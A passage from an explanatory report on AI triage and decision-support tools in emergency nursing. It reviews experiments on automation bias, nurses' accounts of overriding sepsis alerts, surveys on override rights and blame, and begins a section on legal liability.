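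Projections of this kind usually assume that nurses follow the advice equally often for everyone. If they don't, the advice can widen a racial gap in undertriage. In an invented example, nurses working alone undertriage 20 of every 100 critically ill White patients and 30 of every 100 critically ill Black patients, and a tool correctly flags half of the missed patients in each group. If nurses accepted every flag, they would miss 10 and 15, and the gap would shrink from 10 patients to 5. If they accepted 80% of the flags for White patients but only 40% for Black patients, they would miss 12 and 24. That is fewer missed patients in both groups than before, but the gap would grow to 12.

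TriageGO's inputs do not include race or ethnicity, but this does not control how nurses respond to its advice, so only observing nurses as they use the tool can show whether a disparity shrinks. Hinson, Levin and colleagues (2025) studied this question with collaborators at Yale in *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence*. The webinar page summarises the result as more accurate detection of severe illness, "especially for marginalized groups". Three of the seven authors, including Hinson and Levin, list Beckman Coulter Diagnostics, a Danaher company, among their affiliations.

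The finding is more relevant than a projection because nurses had seen the advice. But it is a before-and-after result, so it is open to the same doubts as the rest of the Yale evidence. Patients from some groups may have avoided hospitals more than others during the pandemic and come back with different illnesses. To find out whether the advice itself narrowed the gap, researchers would need to compare how often nurses switched to it for equally ill patients of different races.

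## Experiments in which the advice is sometimes wrong

To measure how often wrong advice misleads nurses, researchers need many cases in which the advice is wrong and the nurse would have been right without it. Live care provides few of them. If a tool is wrong for 10% of patients, and nurses alone would be right for 60% of those, only six in every 100 patients are such cases, and finding them requires establishing the correct triage level for all 100. Researchers cannot ethically add more by showing nurses a false triage level for a real patient. They therefore use old records, images and invented cases, where they know the right answer in advance and can make the advice wrong as often as they need.

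### Gains from correct predictions and losses from misleading ones

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, published an experiment of this kind in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. According to the university's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), it is one of the largest in the field. The participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed the records of 10 past intensive-care patients as if monitoring them remotely.

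Participants saw a chart of each patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, the chart appeared alone or with an algorithm's prediction, annotations, or both. The prediction gave the percentage likelihood that the patient would need emergency care, and the annotations marked the data relevant to the patient's condition. Participants then rated their concern about the patient on a scale up to 10. Good performance meant high concern for emergency patients and low concern for the others.

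*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants performed 53% to 67% better than without assistance when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The percentages are changes in participants' concern, measured relative to how well participants distinguished emergencies from other patients on their own. For example, if unaided participants gave emergency patients an average concern rating of 7 and the others an average of 3, a 100% loss would eliminate that four-point difference.

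The largest losses were nearly twice the largest gains, but the tool would not necessarily do harm on average. If every prediction either improved performance by 60% or worsened it by 108%, gains and losses would cancel out when about 64% of predictions were helpful. Real predictions also fall between these extremes, so the figure is only a rough guide. An average would also hide the emergencies that participants rated as safe, so the researchers want hospitals to examine strong, mediocre and poor predictions separately.

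The algorithm performed poorly on some patients whom unaided participants judged easily. Participants could therefore have corrected some of its mistakes, but they could not reliably tell when it was wrong. Misleading predictions led them to rate emergencies as non-emergencies, and the reverse, in cases they would have handled well alone. Follow-up analyses by Morey and his colleagues suggest that the prediction changed how participants thought about the patient. The researchers do not attribute the errors to laziness or a decision to leave the work to the algorithm.

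The experiment included only 12 licensed nurses, so it provides little evidence about experienced staff. Participants were recruited through a course activity. They judged inpatients from a chart, with laboratory results that a triage nurse would not have, and could not question anyone. The results for the most misleading predictions also depend on a few of the 10 patients.

*Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among practicing clinicians. The study asked 223 physicians and nurses to judge from images whether the skin around a wound was macerated (softened by moisture). Participants first judged images unaided. They then made six decisions each, 1,338 in total, with an image-recognition model's recommendations, some of which were wrong.

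A correct recommendation multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 10, and a wrong one reduced accuracy correspondingly. That increase in odds would raise a 60% chance of being right to 94%, or a 30% chance to 81%. Overall, participants did not do clearly better or worse with the model than without it. That result depends on how many wrong recommendations the researchers included, so it could differ with a more accurate model. Profession made no significant difference to accuracy. Neither did trust in AI, which is another reason not to use a survey of trust to measure how well people use advice.

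### Doubting advice and accepting it anyway

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports an online pilot study that measured trust and behaviour separately in 59 registered nurses and nine physicians. Each participant read 21 invented primary care cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation drafted by the language model GPT-4. Ten recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it, and then learned whether it was correct. They gained 10 points for a good decision and lost 10 for a bad one.

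Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected about 16% of the correct ones. They were somewhat selective, unlike the Swedish ambulance staff, who seem to have followed good and bad advice equally often. They also rated their trust in the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale, after adjustment for other differences. Many still accepted wrong advice, and Choudhury and colleagues suggest that people may accept advice they partly doubt because it looks plausible, saves effort or is hard to check.

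The feedback after each decision does not seem to have made participants much warier of wrong advice. The first four recommendations were correct and the fifth was wrong, and 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted the fifth. The average acceptance rate across all 11 wrong recommendations was 50%. The cases differed in content, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of learning.

The pilot has many limits. The participants were members of a paid survey panel, and nobody verified their credentials. Nurses do not usually diagnose primary care patients, so the task was partly outside their job. One physician checked the cases, which used a 2010 textbook as reference material. The researchers did not randomise which recommendations were wrong, so some of the difference between correct and wrong advice may come from the cases themselves. They also counted 50 unanswered items as rejections.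 Without those items, participants accepted 52% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 13% of the correct ones.

There is a more basic gap. Participants never diagnosed the patients without advice, so the results are agreement rates, not switch rates.

None of these experiments asked nurses to triage patients with a language model's advice. A service in India already works this way, although its developers did not set it up as an experiment. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes how nurses at the organisation Noora Health answer more than 50,000 medical queries a month from caregivers on WhatsApp. A language model classifies each message as an emergency or not and gives a reason. Nurses can report missed emergencies and false alarms.

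Jagga and colleagues use these reports as a live measure of the system's errors, but nurses report only the errors they notice. If the system missed 20 emergencies in a month and nurses accepted its answer in 10 of those cases, the reports would show only the other 10. The system would therefore appear more accurate the more often nurses accepted its wrong answers. Having clinicians classify a sample of messages without seeing the model's answer would avoid this problem.

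### How far experience protects

The clearest evidence that experienced people resist wrong advice better comes from radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), one of the studies that Sánchez reviews, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with a suggested rating on screen. With correct suggestions, very experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time and inexperienced ones 79.7%. With wrong suggestions, the figures fell to 45.5% and 19.8%, widening the gap from under 3 percentage points to almost 26.

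Even very experienced readers were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment had no condition without suggestions, so it cannot show how much of the drop in accuracy came from advice changing readers' minds. Sánchez treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses, not as proof of harm in practice.

Wrong advice also reduced accuracy more among students than among participants overall in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching and trust in radiography*. Participants interpreted radiographic examinations and then saw an AI system's verdict and a heatmap of the areas behind it. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points overall and by 13.0 among students, while wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 among students.

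There is less evidence from nurses. In Kücking and colleagues' study, the odds of a correct decision were 1.89 times as high for participants with longer work experience, 1.40 times as high for those with relevant formal qualifications, and 2.44 times as high for those who had judged wounds well unaided. These figures describe accuracy across all decisions. Tajima cites the work-experience figure as evidence that experienced staff are less susceptible to wrong recommendations, and uses it to support an assumption in the simulation described earlier. But experienced staff could be more accurate overall because they know more about wounds, even if wrong advice misled them as often as it misled less experienced staff.

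In an exploratory result from the pilot by Choudhury and colleagues, participants with more than 10 years' experience showed a larger gap between their trust ratings for correct and wrong advice. But Morey and his colleagues write in AI Frontiers that years of experience do not reliably predict who will recover from an algorithm's mistakes. Skill at the task may matter more than length of service. A nurse with 20 years in surgery may be no better prepared than a new graduate to see that a suggested triage level is wrong for a feverish baby. A department cannot rely on senior nurses to catch most of a tool's errors.

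### Deciding first and seeing advice second

One proposed remedy is to make nurses enter their own triage level before the system shows its advice, so that the advice cannot shape their assessment. But *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that requiring a provisional decision, or delaying the advice, can make people less likely to accept the advice whether it is right or wrong. People also find such systems less useful.

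Deciding first could lower nurses' overall accuracy because it blocks good advice along with bad. Using the accuracy formula with the earlier accuracies of 60% for nurses and 76% for the model, nurses who switch to the model's answer in 80% of disagreements of both kinds are right about 73 patients in 100. If deciding first halves both switch rates, they are right about 66, so the procedure would cause more errors than it prevented. It would improve accuracy if the nurses were more accurate than the model, or if it reduced their acceptance of bad advice much more than their acceptance of good advice.

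Studies in which people decided before seeing the advice have had very different results. The physicians in MARS-ED, who saw a risk score after making a plan, changed one plan in 644. In the radiography experiment, participants also answered first, but they often changed their answers, and they gained more from correct feedback than they lost from wrong feedback. Changing an answer in an experiment has no consequences, whereas a physician who changes a plan may have to cancel an admission or explain the new plan to the patient. Neither study tested whether deciding first helps, because neither included a comparison group that saw the same advice at the start.

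Time pressure complicates the choice of when to show the advice. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two experiments with lay participants. When an AI prediction came at the start, people with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. When people decided first and saw a recommendation afterwards, those with more time were more likely to accept it. In both cases, people in a hurry tended to stay with whatever came first. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, also found that time pressure increased the influence of AI predictions on final judgments. A hurried triage nurse may therefore be less likely to correct the tool's errors when its advice comes first, and less likely to correct their own when they decide first.

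Asking people to decide before they see the advice also takes time. In a third experiment that Mastrianni and colleagues review, lay participants under time pressure answered faster when they saw the advice at the start, and their accuracy was similar.

Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 clinicians trained for emergencies (surgeons, other physicians and advanced practice providers such as nurse practitioners) limited time to decide whether 12 simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The recommendation, which was wrong for three of the 12 patients, appeared at the end of each case, when many participants had already formed an initial view. Participants still made more correct decisions with a summary of the patient's information and a recommendation than with no support, and they took no longer. This supports giving advice late in an assessment without requiring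 clinicians to decide first, but the researchers did not compare this with giving it earlier.

### Explanations

In the Ohio State experiment, adding annotations to the predictions did not significantly change participants' performance, even when the marked data did not support the prediction. Participants followed the misleading prediction despite seeing some evidence against it. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that showing nurses why a tool suggests a level might help them notice when its reasoning is wrong.

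Rayo's explanation is that the prediction was more prominent than the annotations. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo said that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". The form of the task may also have contributed. Participants had to rate their concern as a number, so someone who saw a prediction of 90% could turn it straight into a 9, whereas using the annotations meant interpreting each finding and combining them. Annotations shown without a prediction affected performance in a similar way but less strongly, so they could also mislead.

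Other research on explanations is mixed. Mastrianni and colleagues cite studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance and others in which they increased it. Explanations can also make medical staff more confident in a system even when they consider the explanation poor. One possible reason is that people examine an explanation closely only when the task is difficult or the stakes are high enough to make checking worth the effort. A triage nurse with a queue may have good reason to check but very little time to do it.

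An explanation may also have opposite effects on different users. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and lay people looked at images of skin. Adding explanations to the AI's recommendations did more harm than good in some situations. Orson Xu, the study's lead author, says in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". A beginner may see only that the system has given a reason, whereas an expert can compare that reason with the image.

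How much an explanation helps depends largely on whether it contains information the nurse can use. A message that a patient is at level 2 because of a fast heart rate repeats a number the nurse has just entered. It does not show what the model left out, such as the patient's confusion. KATE's sickle cell alert at UMass Memorial, by contrast, gives the nurse a new fact to check.

Some designers would go further and give only information, with no recommendation. In the experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues, a summary of the patient's information significantly improved decisions when it came with a recommendation, but not on its own. The difference between the two forms of support was not significant, so this study of 35 people cannot show that the recommendation was what helped. Participants disagreed sharply about the recommendation. Some liked checking their decision against it, while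 others thought it lacked nuance and could bias them.

Jagga and colleagues take a different approach to making advice easier to check. Their original system used a flat list of danger signs, which did not capture the decision tree that clinicians followed. In the new version, a language model only extracts the symptoms and the patient's circumstances from the message, using a vocabulary that clinicians wrote. Fixed rules then determine whether the combination is an emergency. A reviewer can therefore tell whether an error came from a misread symptom or a bad rule, which should help developers correct the system. It would take a separate experiment to learn whether nurses would catch more of its errors as they work.

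### Stated confidence

A tool could show a confidence level with its advice, so that nurses check low-confidence advice more carefully. This can work only if the confidence level predicts whether the advice is correct and nurses respond to it. In MADLAD, the confidence colours did predict correctness, but staff followed low-confidence advice almost as often as high-confidence advice.

Lay people also respond weakly to statements about a model's overall accuracy. In one of the speed-dating experiments behind Tajima's simulation, Yin and colleagues told some workers that the model was right 60% of the time and others that it was right 95% of the time. The first group agreed with the model in about 75% of cases and the second in about 82%. All the workers saw the model perform with 80% accuracy, so some may have judged it by what they observed instead of by the stated accuracy.

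A general accuracy figure is also less useful to a nurse than a warning that the tool may be wrong about the patient at the desk. A tool that is right 90% of the time overall may be right only half the time about small children. If nurses do not respond to confidence labels, a hospital could hide low-confidence advice, but nurses might then take a blank screen as reassurance. An experiment would need to compare labelled, hidden and unlabelled advice on the same patients to show which leads to the fewest errors.

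### Training and warnings

Kücking and colleagues recommend training clinicians to assess AI advice critically, but they did not test such training. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice from a language model still misled physicians who had general training in AI literacy. The trial cannot show whether the training reduced this effect, because all the participants had received it.

Training on a particular tool's weaknesses seems more promising than general advice to be critical, and it would fit Lee and See's recommendation that trust should be specific. The experiments described here did not test such training.

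Warnings are easier to provide than training, and one experiment supports their use. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, participants classified images of tissue samples with help from an AI system that gave wrong recommendations for one type of sample, then classified more samples without it. Earlier research had found that people keep making the system's mistake after they stop using it. In this experiment, a warning about the risk of error reduced that carry-over. A triage tool's errors could therefore persist in nurses' own judgments during an outage, and a warning might reduce this effect.

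The system in that experiment made its errors on the same type of sample every time, so an alert participant could probably spot the pattern. Errors in triage are more varied. The students in the flight and prescribing experiments described earlier also knew that the software could be wrong, and many still made errors by relying on it. People may stop heeding a general warning once they have seen the tool give good advice many times. A warning about a particular kind of patient could stay effective for longer, but a hospital can write one only after it has found out which patients the tool gets wrong.

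### What the laboratory leaves out

The share of wrong advice in these experiments is much higher than a hospital would accept. In the pilot by Choudhury and colleagues, more than half of the recommendations were wrong. The table applies their acceptance rates to more accurate advice, on the assumption that the rates would stay the same.

| Share of advice that is correct | Wrong advice accepted, per 100 recommendations | Correct advice rejected, per 100 recommendations |
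|---|---|---|
| 48%, as in the pilot | 26 | 8 |
| 76% | 12 | 13 |
| 90% | 5 | 15 |

In the pilot, accepting wrong advice was a more common mistake than rejecting correct advice. If the advice were right 90% of the time, rejecting correct advice would be three times as common as accepting wrong advice, although each wrong recommendation a nurse accepted could do more harm. An experiment in which the advice is often wrong can therefore make over-reliance look like the main problem when under-reliance would cause more mistakes in practice.

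The rates would probably be different in a hospital, however. Laboratory participants who see frequent errors have reason to be suspicious, while nurses who have seen a tool give good advice for months may stop checking it. If so, the nurses would accept a larger share of the wrong advice than the participants did, and reject a smaller share of the correct advice.

Workload would tend to act in the same direction. Most participants in these experiments judged one case at a time without interruptions, and AHRQ notes that people are particularly likely to over-rely on automation when busy or short of time. In the pilot by Choudhury and colleagues, the half of participants given a 45-second limit accepted 50.5% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 49.5% for those without a limit. But the two groups judged different cases, so the similarity does not show that time pressure is harmless.

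Other features of the laboratory may exaggerate the influence of advice. Participants may try less hard to avoid mistakes because the patients are invented and nobody can be harmed. A participant with only a chart also has little evidence to check the advice against, whereas a triage nurse can see that the patient is grey and sweating, ask another question or repeat a blood-pressure reading. Experiments with actors as patients could restore some of this evidence without putting anyone at risk.

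A nurse in a hospital can also ask a colleague, who may catch an error. But the colleague's help may be less independent if they have seen the same suggestion on the screen.

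## What nurses report about following and overriding algorithms

Trials and before-and-after studies measure how often nurses follow advice, but they do not show whether nurses felt free to reject it. A nurse who changes a triage level after seeing advice may have found it convincing, or may have disagreed with it and wanted to avoid trouble with a manager. Both count as a switch in a trial. Most of the evidence on whether nurses feel free to reject advice comes from interviews, surveys and cases that nurses have described to journalists.

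### Two sepsis alerts

Two American nurses have described disagreements with algorithms in detail. Both cases involved alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, rather than suggested triage levels.

Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, received an alert that one of her patients had sepsis. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal article, reports that she was sure the alert was wrong because the algorithm had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia. She said hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol when the system flagged a patient. Nurses needed a physician's approval to override it, and she said she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, which could expose him to infection and add to his costs. The test was negative. Beebe told the newspaper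 that such situations caused her "moral distress".

UC Davis gave the newspaper a different account of its rules. It said that algorithms are a starting point for assessment, and that it recommends but does not require steps such as taking blood after an alert. It also said that a nurse who strongly disagrees should use clinical judgement and contact the physician, and that nurses do not face discipline for an override "unless it is something that is blatantly against standards of care".

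In both accounts, a nurse who wants to skip the blood test has to involve a physician. The hospital's exception also does not rule out Beebe's fear, because a nurse who skips the test cannot know how managers will judge that choice if the patient does have sepsis. But the negative result does not prove that the protocol was bad. Leukaemia makes serious infection more likely, and a hospital that tests such patients cautiously will get many negative results.

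Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a nurse, Adam Hart, who refused to follow the protocol for a sepsis alert. He was helping in the emergency department at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The alert appeared while he was still listening to the ambulance report. The charge nurse, who was supervising, told him to take the woman to a room, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

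Hart examined the woman and found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give her the fluid anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A physician who overheard them ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding volume. Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), produced with the Associated Press, reports instead that the patient received a slow infusion of fluids. The hospital told Scientific American that it could not comment on a specific case, but that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgement of its staff.

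The alert may have been correct. Dialysis patients can have sepsis, and neither article reports whether this woman did. Hart objected to the treatment the protocol called for after the alert, so a more accurate model might not have prevented the dispute. The alert also gave a supervisor a reason to overrule the nurse who had examined the patient. An experiment in which each participant decides alone cannot detect that effect.

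### What carries over to triage

A sepsis alert can trigger tests and treatment that a nurse may not be allowed to skip without a physician's agreement. Nurses normally assign triage levels on their own authority, so they have more freedom to disagree with a triage model. Sepsis software's error rate is also a poor guide to the error rate of KATE or TriageGO.

The two cases are relevant to triage because a hospital can attach similar rules to a suggested level. For example, it might require blood tests for every feverish patient the tool puts in level 2. Some hospitals already restrict overrides, as with the one-level limit on departures from TriageGO's advice.

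### Interviews with emergency nurses in Shanghai

In interviews, triage nurses describe less open conflict and more uncertainty about who is in charge. For *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* (2026), Mao, Liu and colleagues interviewed 18 triage nurses at two large Shanghai hospitals between September and December 2025. Ten had used an AI triage system. The interviews lasted 24 to 52 minutes, and the researchers stopped recruiting when three interviews in a row produced no new themes. Two researchers coded the transcripts independently, and the nurses checked the transcripts and the resulting themes.

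The nurses thought AI triage could speed up decisions and reduce inconsistency caused by fatigue or inexperience. They worried that it might make mistakes in complex cases, leak patient data or freeze during busy periods. One recalled so many pop-up windows during a single entry that five or six patients were queuing by the end. The nurses wanted accurate information, a connection to the hospital's other systems and clear rules on responsibility.

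Nurses who had used a system said they could change its result when it conflicted with their own judgement, but no clear rule set the limits of this power. "Should I take the lead or should AI take the lead?" one nurse asked. Another wanted to know who would be responsible if a nurse followed the system strictly and a patient received care too late. Beebe feared blame for departing from an algorithm, but without a clear rule, a nurse may also have reason to fear the consequences of following one.

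Mao and colleagues argue that junior nurses may follow the system because they lack experience, while senior nurses hesitate to correct it for fear of a dispute. If so, the nurses best able to catch its mistakes would sometimes keep quiet. This is plausible, but none of the published quotations describes a nurse doing so, and the researchers did not observe triage decisions. Head nurses also helped recruit the participants, so the participants may have been reluctant to criticise their hospitals.

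Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Role reconstruction and competency requirements of emergency nurses*, interviewed 22 Shanghai emergency nurses who used AI tools or other smart devices daily, five of them in triage. These nurses also reported a lighter workload and blurred role boundaries. This is only limited confirmation of the other study's findings, because the two studies share six authors and an ethics approval number.

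### Swedish nurses and decision software

Swedish interviews show that nurses can find software a relief as well as a constraint. For *The perspectives of Swedish registered nurses about managing difficult calls* (2021), Holmström, Kaminsky and colleagues interviewed 24 nurses at three emergency dispatch centres. Decision software in such centres often applies fixed rules written by people. Some nurses found calls about immediate threats to life easy because they just followed the protocol, while others found the same calls difficult and were emotionally affected by them.

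The software had no search term for some rare problems, which left nurses without support in situations they might never have met before. One nurse described being unable to identify some callers' problems from experience or with the software, and added, "But I register that something's wrong." Nurses used to following a protocol therefore still need independent judgement for the cases it does not cover.

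Fager, Rantala and colleagues (2025), in *Nurses' use of an advisory decision support system in ambulance services*, interviewed 13 Swedish ambulance nurses whose software helped them assess patients and refer them to the right level of care. The nurses said the software made them more secure in their assessments, gave them more professional pride, and helped them manage stress and explain their decisions to patients. But Fager and colleagues warn that new support systems can threaten nursing values as ambulance services rely more on protocols.

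Nurses worry about responsibility even when they are not disagreeing with software. *Structural empowerment of triage nurses in the redirection of low-acuity patients* reports interviews with eight Swiss triage nurses who had just sent patients elsewhere for care. One called the triage tool good but very restrictive. Another said the problem with sending patients away was "the responsibility if something goes wrong". Some of the fear nurses report would therefore exist without an algorithm.

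### Surveys on overrides and blame

Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent survey of triage nurses on this subject, *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention*. They invited all 196 eligible nurses at nine Shanghai hospitals and analysed 162 responses. All had used the same AI triage tool for at least three months. The tool suggested one of four triage levels, and the nurse made the final decision.

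The survey measured psychological safety, meaning nurses' sense that they could use, question or override the advice, or report concerns about it, without fear of blame or punishment. Nurses who scored one standard deviation higher on psychological safety had, on average, a 0.40 standard deviation more favourable attitude to the tool, after adjusting for how well it fitted their work and how clear its explanations were. Nurses with a more favourable attitude were also more willing to keep using the tool. Worry about errors and legal consequences may have weakened this link, but the evidence for this was weak.

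A hospital that wants nurses to use a tool may therefore gain by protecting those who override it, as managers at UMass Memorial promised to do. But the survey cannot establish cause and effect. Nurses who like a tool may disagree with it less often and so have less reason to fear blame. Jiang and colleagues measured attitudes and intentions rather than behavior, so their results also do not show whether nurses who felt safer overrode the tool more often or more accurately.

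In an older survey by National Nurses United, the largest American nurses' union, 24% of 1,042 registered nurses said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interests, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Of these nurses, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor. About 16% of all respondents had therefore received a prompt that they thought was bad for patients and could not override on their own authority.

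That figure is not an estimate for emergency departments. The question covered staffing as well as patient care, nobody checked whether the nurses or the algorithms were right, and the union campaigns on the issue. The individual cases are limited in a similar way, because Beebe is a union representative and newspapers are unlikely to report on a nurse who overrides an alert without any objection. The cases and surveys support the claim that nurses can come under pressure from rules and supervisors to act against their judgement. To find out how often this happens, researchers would need to count all disagreements with a tool, including those nobody contested.

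Some nurses may also misunderstand the rules, and a written right to override has little effect if nurses do not believe they have it. At UC Davis, the nurse described the sepsis protocol as a requirement, though the hospital called it a recommendation. In the survey *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, 60% of nurses with AI tools at work said their employer had not provided adequate training.

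### How advice becomes an instruction

Hospitals usually insist that staff make the final decision, but what they require after an alert or an override can make it hard for a nurse to reject an algorithm's advice.

Mandatory follow-up is the best-documented of these pressures. In Henderson, the protocol linked an alert to a specific treatment. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that staff must evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team, although he estimates that about half are false. National Nurses United (2024) quotes him in its magazine as saying that he has to call the attending physician, that both then write a report, and that false alerts can take nearly an hour. Kaiser told Scientific American that care teams make the decisions and that it rigorously tests and continuously monitors its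 tools. These alerts did not come from triage models, so we can only infer that hospitals will attach similar duties to triage advice.

Nurses also report needing approval to override, in Beebe's account and in the union's survey. None of this evidence compares override rates with and without such a requirement, so its effect on decisions is an inference. Requiring a written reason for each override would also take time. Mao and colleagues put triage at three to five minutes per patient, or 300 to 500 minutes for 100 patients. If a nurse disagrees with the tool about 30 of them and each reason takes two minutes to write, overriding every time adds an hour. Since accepting the advice may take one click, a nurse with a long queue might override only in the most serious disagreements. But written reasons can help nurses defend their decisions later and help developers see where a tool fails,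 so a quick menu of reasons may be better than requiring no reason.

A hospital with records like Yale's could track how often each nurse agrees with a tool, which could add to the pressure on nurses. Nurses at UMass Memorial feared punishment, but there is no evidence that managers there used KATE to punish them. If managers elsewhere rewarded agreement, nurses could raise their agreement rates by accepting wrong advice.

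Nurses might also change what they enter until the software gives the triage level they want. *Tinkering and overruling the computer decision support system (2020)* describes the working strategies of Dutch telephone triage nurses. The review *Consistency of decision support software-integrated telephone triage and associated factors* includes studies in which staff could choose which of the software's algorithms to use and could overrule its result. If nurses can get the level they want by changing their entries or choosing another algorithm, the records may show agreement even when they disagreed with the software's first answer.

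Unequal blame could influence nurses even without a formal rule. Suppose a nurse is 70% sure that a suggested level is wrong. If managers blame a wrong override and a wrong acceptance equally, overriding is safer. If they blame a wrong override four times as heavily, the expected blame is 1.2 for overriding (0.3 × 4) and 0.7 for accepting (0.7 × 1). A nurse who wanted to avoid blame would accept advice that is probably wrong, and would override only when more than 80% sure. The nurses' fear of blame is documented. The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody has measured this ratio in triage.

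Clinicians quoted by Becker's Hospital Review warned that nurses who are penalised for overriding an algorithm will rely on it more. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at a Michigan hospital, said newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations. Their trust may reflect inexperience rather than fear of being penalised.

Pressure to comply can also help patients by leading nurses to accept more good advice. In *A qualitative study of employees’ opinions on establishing a generic call-centre*, some staff wanted mandatory decision support because they expected it to make telephone triage better and more consistent. Others thought it would stop them from using clinical judgement. The study also cites research suggesting that mandatory software can identify patients who understate their symptoms.

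The case for letting nurses override the model is strongest when they have information it lacks, as Hart did when he saw the catheter. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, told Scientific American that models never have all the information a clinician has, such as how a patient walks or answers questions. A rule that nurses must give a specific reason for overriding would have allowed Hart's objection, but it could block a nurse who can say only that a patient looks unwell.

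Nurses' impressions can contain useful information. Researchers at Columbia University built a model called CONCERN from nurses' records, including how often nurses checked a patient and notes such as "seems off". According to Becker's Hospital Review, it warned of deterioration five to 26 hours earlier than traditional methods in initial results. *UCSF CODEX's Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study* describes a later randomised trial in which deaths and sepsis fell. A hospital that blocked overrides based on a nurse's unease could lose the kind of information CONCERN depends on.

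### What unions, professional bodies and hospitals want

National Nurses United wants nurses to be able to override AI when "clinically appropriate, without the threat of discipline or discharge". This leaves unclear who decides whether an override was appropriate, and UC Davis's exception for breaches of standards has the same problem. The union also wants developers and employers to prove that tools are safe before using them. Michelle Mahon, who speaks for the union, told Euronews that the aim of the technology is to "automate, de-skill and ultimately replace caregivers".

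Professional bodies put more emphasis on governance. In April 2026, nursing leaders convened by the American Nurses Association (2026) identified over-reliance and unclear liability as significant risks and called for nurse-led guardrails. The American Academy of Nursing says that AI tools used in individual care should explain their outputs clearly. In *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation*, Luo and Lu (2026) argue that hospital policies should guarantee nurses' right to override AI, because without it a nurse who challenges AI "risks looking obstructionist rather than responsible".

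Euronews reports that hospital administrators see AI as a way to help nurses gather information and communicate with patients when staff are scarce. But some of the hospitals' own nursing technology leaders warn, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Nursing leaders urge caution as AI spreads in care*, that nurses without proper training may trust a tool too much or miss its mistakes. Training could help nurses notice errors, but it would not have removed Beebe's fear of discipline, because she already believed the alert was wrong.

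Many nurses welcome tools that have proved useful. At Mount Sinai in New York, a wound-care nurse proposed a model to predict bedsores and now trains colleagues to use it. Robbie Freeman, a former bedside nurse who leads the hospital's digital work, told Scientific American that adoption is high partly because of that nurse's enthusiasm. Patricia Dykes, a nurse researcher at Brigham & Women's Hospital in Boston, argues that early warning tools can increase nurses' autonomy. When CONCERN, which her hospital uses, rates a patient as at risk, it prompts the nurse to work out why and does not dictate a particular treatment.

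A hospital's own assessment can also support nurses' objections. UC Davis tested BioButton, a wearable sensor that tracks vital signs, on a ward where Beebe and other nurses had questioned it. Beebe found its alerts vague and said nurses usually noticed the sickest patients sooner. The hospital decided not to adopt the device because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

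Keck Medicine of USC in Los Angeles planned to introduce software that estimates how much nursing care each patient needs, which affects staffing rather than triage. National Nurses United reports that nurses demanded to bargain and were preparing to picket when managers issued a memo stating that only a registered nurse could make the final decision about the hours of care needed. Shin, one of the nurses, said it was now up to them to enforce that rule by objecting when the software rated a patient's needs too low.

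## What the law asks of the nurse, the hospital and the manufacturer

Suppose a 61-year-old man walks into an American emergency department with pain between his shoulder blades. The pain began suddenly that morning but has eased, and his vital signs are close to normal. A model suggests triage level 3, the nurse agrees, and the man sits in the waiting room. Ninety minutes later he collapses with a tear in the aorta, and he dies that evening. His family could sue the nurse, the hospital and the company that made the model.

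State negligence and product liability law, which varies by state, would govern most of these claims. Courts developed it long before nurses saw a model's advice. The newer rules on decision software mostly concern what hospitals and manufacturers must do before a patient is harmed.

### When the nurse and the model are both wrong

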